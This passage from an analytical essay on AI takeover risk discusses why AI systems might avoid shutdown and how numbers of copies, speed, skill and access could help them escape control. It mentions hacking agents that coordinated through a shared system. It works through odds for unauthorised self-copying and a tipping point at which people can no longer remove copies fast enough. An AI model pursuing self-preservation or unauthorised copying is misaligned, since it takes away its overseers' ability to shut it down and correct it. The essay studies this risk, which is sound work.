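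Researchers and commentators also disagree about why AI systems would have goals opposed to ours. One common answer is that staying in operation helps with almost any goal, so a capable system would try to avoid being switched off. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry objects that this argument rests on contested assumptions about how intelligence relates to motivation. He considers natural selection a better-established source of selfish behaviour. If he is right, the danger depends mainly on whether people keep control of copying, which makes the fourth premise more important than the third.

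### What do numbers add to speed, skill and access?

The July agents succeeded partly because there were many of them, but they were also skilled hackers who had found a shared system to communicate through. A thousand agents without those skills would have achieved nothing. The table lists the four advantages separately.

| Advantage | What it could allow | Could more copies replace it? |
|---|---|---|
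| Number | Many tasks or attempts at once | |
| Speed | Finishing a plan before people can react | Only if copies can divide the work |
| Skill | Tasks that people or weaker systems can't do | Not if every copy lacks the same skill |
| Access | Use of money, servers, machines or weapons | No, although more copies may find more openings |

Hendrycks's argument relies heavily on speed. He suggests that an AI system might think a million times faster than a person, so that one second for us would be like 11 days for it. A large number of slower copies could match that speed when reading a million documents, but not when each step in a plan depends on the one before.

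Skill depends less on numbers for AI systems than it did for early humans. In the ecocultural models, a group needed enough people to maintain its skills. A trained AI system keeps its skills even if only one copy is running, and every new copy has them immediately, so a growing population doesn't need time to learn them. This removes one of the main reasons numbers mattered in those models, because a million copies are no more skilled than one unless they learn different things and share what they learn.

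Greater numbers are most useful when a single success is enough. If an attempt at unauthorised copying had a 13% chance of success, 20 independent attempts would have a 94% chance of at least one success. The migrant bands in Kolodny and Feldman's neutral model benefited from numbers in the same way. Attempts by identical copies may not be independent, though. If the first fails because the model lacks a skill, the other 19 will probably fail too.

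Numbers could also determine the outcome if people's ability to remove copies is limited. Suppose unauthorised copies increase by 10% per day, and people can find and remove up to 1,000 per day. A population of 5,000 gains 500 copies on the first day and loses 1,000, so it soon disappears. One of 20,000 gains 2,000, loses 1,000 and keeps growing. The tipping point is 10,000. As in the Lotka-Volterra equations when competition is strong, the outcome depends on the starting numbers, even though the copies in both cases are identical. This holds only if people have to remove the copies one at a time. If all 20,000 were running in a data centre that people could switch off, people could stop them all at once, however many there were.
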